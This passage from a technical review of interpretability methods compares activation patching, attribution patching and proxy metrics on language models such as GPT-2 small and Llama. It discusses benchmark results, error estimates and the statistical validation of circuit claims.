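For the leading name mover in GPT-2 small, denoising and noising have very different effects. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted version had three different names instead of a repeated one. Copying the head's clean activation into the corrupted prompt (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575. Copying its corrupted activation into the clean prompt (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. Among the model's 144 heads, this one ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising.

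Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All of them are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising, because their output is of little use unless other heads are also processing a repeated name. A researcher who used either method alone would leave out heads that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit illustrated the same problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large it can be in real models, using the rank correlation between the two methods across all heads:

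| Model and task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, matching a verb to its subject | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small, John-and-Mary task, names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, John-and-Mary task, three different names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium, John-and-Mary task, three different names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL, choosing a later year | 0.10 |

Agreement is best when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. The researchers prove that, for a smooth output measure, the interaction satisfies

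$$\lvert\text{interaction}\rvert \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\kappa,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the states involved. Similar prompts keep both changes small. But choosing similar prompts isn't a cure, because it can hide components. When the names are only swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, and the four induction heads that help to detect it drop out of the top 26 by noising.

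Interactions between groups of heads can be as large. Ablating the 26 heads of the published John-and-Mary circuit, by replacing their activations with those from the corrupted prompt, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. No single number can describe the contribution of these 118 heads, because its sign depends on whether the circuit is intact.

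The division into a denoising effect and an interaction holds by definition, so it applies to any model, but the interactions are harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues associate negative interactions with backup heads, yet three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. To learn which components are interacting, researchers still have to ablate them together.

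### Whether a head carries a computation

Quirke asks for more than an effect on the answer. The clock-time heads in Qwen, which mattered for the task but did not carry the operation of addition, come from a wider study of three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The models answered five families of question, about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as being odd or even, dates, and clock times. Quirke applied four tests to attention heads:

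- Necessity: zeroing the heads harms one family of questions more than the others.
- Decodability: a probe can read the kind of question from the heads' activations.
- Same-prompt repair: after the ablation, restoring a head's own activation undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: copying a head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original operation, and does so more than matched controls.

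Qwen's clock-time heads passed the first three tests. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage, but restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%, so the head matters mainly while the model processes the question. The head failed the fourth test because the transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by less than the same-operation control did (1.209 against 1.338). The patch also made answers in impossible formats more likely, so it evidently transferred something much broader than "add".

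Elsewhere, transfer often did nothing.

| Model and questions | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in the other operation's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, properties of numbers | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3, comparison (one head) | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3, comparison (another head) | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

A head could produce this combination by supplying a constant that the model depends on, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons seem to. Copying the head's output from another prompt would then change nothing, because the constant is the same in both prompts. The probes show that the heads' activations vary with the question, but the model might not use that variation. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros would help test this explanation.

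Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, with 25 prompts per family, and most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals. A failed transfer also doesn't show that a head lacks "add". The prompt still contains the request for subtraction, and other heads that read it might outweigh the transferred head.

Positive controls only partly address this. Adding a known function vector to Qwen's activations raised the model's success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't state the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector never worked. Quirke also trained a tiny Transformer three times to add and subtract. In one run, the model formed a compact representation of the operation, and changing that representation overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for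 the strongest random control. The other two runs formed no such representation, so they couldn't test the method. Nobody has yet shown that these tests would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large model when the prompt asks for a different one. Quirke therefore concludes only that no tested head passed all four tests, not that no such head exists.

### Three claims of different strength

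A successful patch is enough to support the weakest claim, that a component or direction can change the output. The direction in GPT-2's MLP meets this standard, even though the model doesn't use it. An engineer may need no more than this to steer a model or edit a fact, provided they test the change in many contexts.

To claim that a component is needed in a given setting, researchers have to remove it, or what it carries, from an otherwise normal run and show that performance falls. Quirke's heads meet this standard, but GPT-2's MLP doesn't. The setting includes the prompts, whatever replaces the removed part, and the state of the other components, as the 118 heads outside the John-and-Mary circuit show.

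Neither kind of evidence establishes that a component carries a particular computation. The MLP direction shifted the answer the right way on sentences it wasn't trained on, even though the model didn't need the layer. Quirke's heads were needed but didn't transfer. Passing both kinds of test would be stronger evidence, but a patch that passes might still work by a route the model doesn't normally use, so researchers also have to trace where the signal comes from and what uses it.

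Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8. Patching along it flipped 74.8% of answers, and 63.1% after they removed the part that the name movers can't read. They separately calculated the direction that would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the direction found by DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads already known to produce the position signal write to the DAS direction. Wu and colleagues, who disagree with them on much else, found the signal in the same place, and their patching flipped about 70% of answers. The claim that this direction carries the position of the repeated name is therefore well supported for sentences of this type. But the researchers could check it this thoroughly only because earlier work had identified the heads that write the signal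 and the heads that read it, and few tasks have been mapped in such detail.

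## Can cheap measurements be checked against interventions and then trusted?

Researchers will study few tasks as thoroughly as the John-and-Mary task. A practical compromise is to search a model with a proxy metric, intervene on the components it picks out, and record how often the two methods agree. Defenders of proxy metrics already recommend them for screening, and each claim about function would still rest on an intervention, as critics want. But the compromise saves work only if agreement on the components that researchers check predicts agreement on the ones they don't.

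### Attribution patching

The best-known cheap substitute for activation patching is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in a 2023 blog post. Suppose $M$ is the output metric, such as a logit difference, and a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on another. Patching in $a'$ changes the metric by $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. Attribution patching estimates this change as

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M,$$

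where the gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the metric changes as each number in the activation changes.

Running the model once on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the gradient for every component at once. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts about 10,000 connections between components in GPT-2 small, so patching them one at a time takes about 10,000 runs for each pair of prompts.

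The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly as the patch is applied. If the metric is $a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Or suppose a later neuron outputs 0 until $a$ exceeds 2, and $a - 2$ after that. The same patch raises its output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

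Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the estimate's error in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On GPT-2 small's name task, one head ranked seventh by patching but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who followed up only the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have missed it.

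Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a curvature term, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. For $a^2$, the term adds the missing 4. For the neuron with a threshold, it adds nothing, because the curvature at the starting point is also zero. The correction usually helped in their tests and moved the underrated head up to 12th. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

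Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. With enough points, the average gives the right answer in both examples above. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this separately for every head would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in an eight-billion-parameter model. Li and Subramani used a much faster version in their study of circuits. It moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other and scores all components together, but it is not exact.

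### What a shortlist misses

Suppose researchers use a proxy to pick 50 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and ablation confirms that 30 of them matter. The proxy's precision, the share of its picks that are right, is 60%. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers also ablate 50 heads drawn at random from the other 974, and 3 of these matter. At that rate of 6%, about 58 of the 974 probably matter. The proxy therefore found 30 of about 88 important heads, or 34%.

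Nobody could calculate the second figure without the random sample, because a precision of 60% is compatible with finding nearly all the important heads or only a small fraction of them. The estimate is still very uncertain because it rests on a count of only three. A 95% confidence interval for the number of important heads missed runs from about 12 to 161, which puts the share the proxy found between 16% and 71%.

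This proxy is still useful for finding a few important heads to study, since 50 random ablations would have turned up only about four. It would be a poor basis for claiming that the 30 heads are the whole mechanism. Ablating heads one at a time can also miss important heads that have backups, in both the shortlist and the random sample.

The shortlist can't replace the random sample, because the proxy's largest scores may have different errors from the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this on neurons in three models. They patched the neurons with the largest estimated effects, found the typical error, and corrected all the other estimates by that amount. This made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the average error on the name task in Gemma-2-9B.

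They then used part of the same budget of 256 exact measurements per layer on a sample that included small estimates as well as large ones. Correcting the estimates for the remaining neurons by the typical error in this sample reduced the average error on Gemma's three tasks by 17% to 26%, compared with checking only the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the sample adds little for a researcher who wants only those effects.

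### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. It covers four language models and four kinds of task: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The test keeps a share $k$ of the connections, starting from the top of the ranking, and overwrites the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then measures faithfulness $f(k)$, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with everything overwritten and 1 if it matches the full model.

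The benchmark summarises the results over all circuit sizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk.$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform well, even if they do better than the full model. CMD penalises any difference from the full model, so 0 is best. The table gives CMD on the name task. The last column, where higher is better, comes from a model with a known circuit.

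| How the method ranks connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Similarity of vectors | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | | | 0.28 |

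The similarity method keeps a connection if the vector one component writes resembles the vector the next one reads. Apart from random ranking, it is the only method in the table that uses neither interventions nor gradients. It beat a random ranking in eight of the 11 combinations of model and task, and attribution patching beat it in all 11. The comparison favours attribution patching, which uses the same kind of contrasting prompt as the test. But the similarity method did worse than chance in Llama, so it is a bad way to find circuits there.

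Patching each connection did surprisingly badly in Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. They also point out that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

If later heads compensate for the one being patched, a proxy metric should not aim to agree with one-at-a-time patching. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small's name task. One-at-a-time patching gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When the researchers stopped later heads from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60. A proxy that matched one-at-a-time patching perfectly would therefore rank the backup heads above the name movers.

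Later entries have raised the benchmark scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the scores from several methods. This raised CPR on GPT-2 small's name task from 1.85, the score for attribution patching with integrated gradients, to 2.43. By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution*, which learns its ranking by gradient descent, led the public leaderboard with an average of 5.6. The runner-up averaged 1.95.

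A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of exactly 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the models do. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges this flaw in CPR. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used CMD to compare their own method with the leader's published circuits, theirs did better. The top methods on the leaderboard are therefore good for finding components that promote an answer, but they don't necessarily give the best account of how a model normally reaches it.

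### Systems with known mechanisms

A circuit can perform well in these tests and still contain the wrong connections. To check for this, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of partly artificial Transformers made for this purpose. Mueller and colleagues followed its example and trained a model to perform the name task with a circuit they had specified.

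The last column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a random connection in this circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Patching each connection scored 0.28, again with fewer examples. The similarity method scored 0.71, the same as attribution patching with integrated gradients, although it did far worse in every ordinary model. Success on a model with a planted circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary models, perhaps because ordinary training produces messier mechanisms.

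Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether more than 30 metrics could detect a mismatch between a system and its explanation. They simulated ten systems with widely accepted explanations, then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. The metrics included some that compare outputs and some based on probes. Only metrics based on interventions reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when the researchers also intervened on parts that the explanation left out.

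For example, someone might claim that a model adds two numbers and stores the sum in one component. Changing that component tests whether it has the claimed effect. But the claim also implies that a second component, left out of the explanation, doesn't affect the sum. Unless researchers also change the second component, they could accept an explanation that omits part of the mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error, a metric that averages the gap between what an explanation predicts and what the system does over many such interventions. It passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 interventions. But they designed it after seeing how other metrics performed on the same ten systems, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. They also specified by hand which parts of each system corresponded to which parts of the explanation, and finding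 that correspondence is much of the work of explaining a language model.

### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often look at results during an experiment and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. They may also add tests where they suspect a failure. Either habit can make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid in both cases.

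The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The quantity to estimate is the average score over that whole population, with each score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the measured average will be within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

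This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher checks after every test and stops when the result looks favourable. Replacing $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ fixes this. These smaller error probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the researcher can stop at any time, but the margin after 1,000 tests grows to 9.5 points. A version that also accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

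A researcher who looks for failures can still estimate the average over the stated population by weighting the results. If the search draws one kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in that population, each result of that kind counts half. For handwritten-digit networks and for circuits that perform GPT-2 small's name task, the intervals supported some claims of high fidelity but showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

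The intervals apply only to the stated population. For example, one kind of test replaces the value of each variable in an explanation, with some probability, with its value on another input. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the test much more severe, so a certificate obtained at 0.1 may not hold at 0.5.

### Training an explanation to survive ablation

Instead of explaining a model and then checking the explanation, researchers can use ablation to find one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

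$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. The output should stay the same when the other pieces are ablated, wholly or partly, in any combination.

Testing combinations matters because two pieces can hide each other's effects. Suppose one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes the answer. With 20 supposedly unnecessary pieces, there are more than a million combinations to remove, and a random sample could easily miss the harmful ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the ablations that do the most damage and train the pieces to withstand them.

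This makes the decomposition less likely to mislead than one trained only to reproduce activations, but training for a property doesn't guarantee it. The search only approximates a test of every combination, and it covers only the text used in training. Resistance to ablation also doesn't prove that these are the only pieces that would pass, or that a person has described them correctly. A good score on a test is also less informative when the decomposition was trained to pass that test.

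Independent tests are more convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand, changing how it predicts emotions. They call this a proof of concept. The edit supports their account of the part they changed, in a model far smaller than those in general use.

### From one model or task to the next

The main objection to trusting a proxy after a successful check is that the agreement may not carry over to other cases. Hinostroza and colleagues found, for example, that the cosine-similarity score was a much weaker guide to a layer's importance in OLMo than in Pythia. Attribution patching comes much closer to an intervention, but its accuracy also varies. The table shows Zhang and Wang's error figures, in percent, for the five components with the largest effects.

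| Model | Name task | Choosing a later year | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 44.1 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | | | 60.8 |

On the name task, a check in any one of these models would have been a fair guide to the others. It would have been a poor guide to factual recall, where the errors were two to three times as large. The task may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers altered the prompts by swapping names for the name task and by inserting a random token for the other two. The 7.4% figure is doubtful because the test needs each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma splits them.

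A method that works well on one model can fail on another. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, a method that traces whole paths through a model had a near-perfect CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small's name task. On the same task in Qwen2.5, it scored 0.57, not far below the 0.72 for a random ranking. Agreement between methods can also depend on the kind of component. *Matryoshka attribution* found that its rankings and those of weaker gradient-based methods differed mainly over MLPs, so a check on attention heads alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

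A correction may fail on other prompts even when the model and task stay the same. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of attention heads exactly on some prompts and used the results to correct the average estimates on others. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the name task in one of them. They think the increase may have occurred because they chose heads with large estimated effects for the exact measurements.

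Descriptions of what a component does need the same caution. Earlier researchers had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head" based on its behaviour on the name task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that on 150 passages of more varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for the name task, but it isn't a general description of the head.

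*Matryoshka attribution* applied component rankings from one task to another in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they transferred well between several arithmetic tasks, which relied on two of the same heads. Rankings transferred better when components had similar scores on both tasks. Researchers could use this similarity to decide where an old result is likely to hold, but they would have to score the new task to measure it.

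Zhang and Wang distrust an estimate if the ratio of the curvature term's size to the original estimate's size is above 0.3, a check that needs no new patching. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so the ratio is better for choosing what to recheck than for rejecting results.

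Researchers therefore need a new random sample for each new model, task or type of component, but it needn't be large. If they ablate about 60 randomly chosen heads that the proxy discarded and none of them matters, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the discarded heads matter when ablated alone. In a model with 1,024 heads, the proxy could still have discarded almost 50 important ones. A sample of this size is enough for choosing which heads to study first, but researchers would need many more ablations to claim that they had found every important head.
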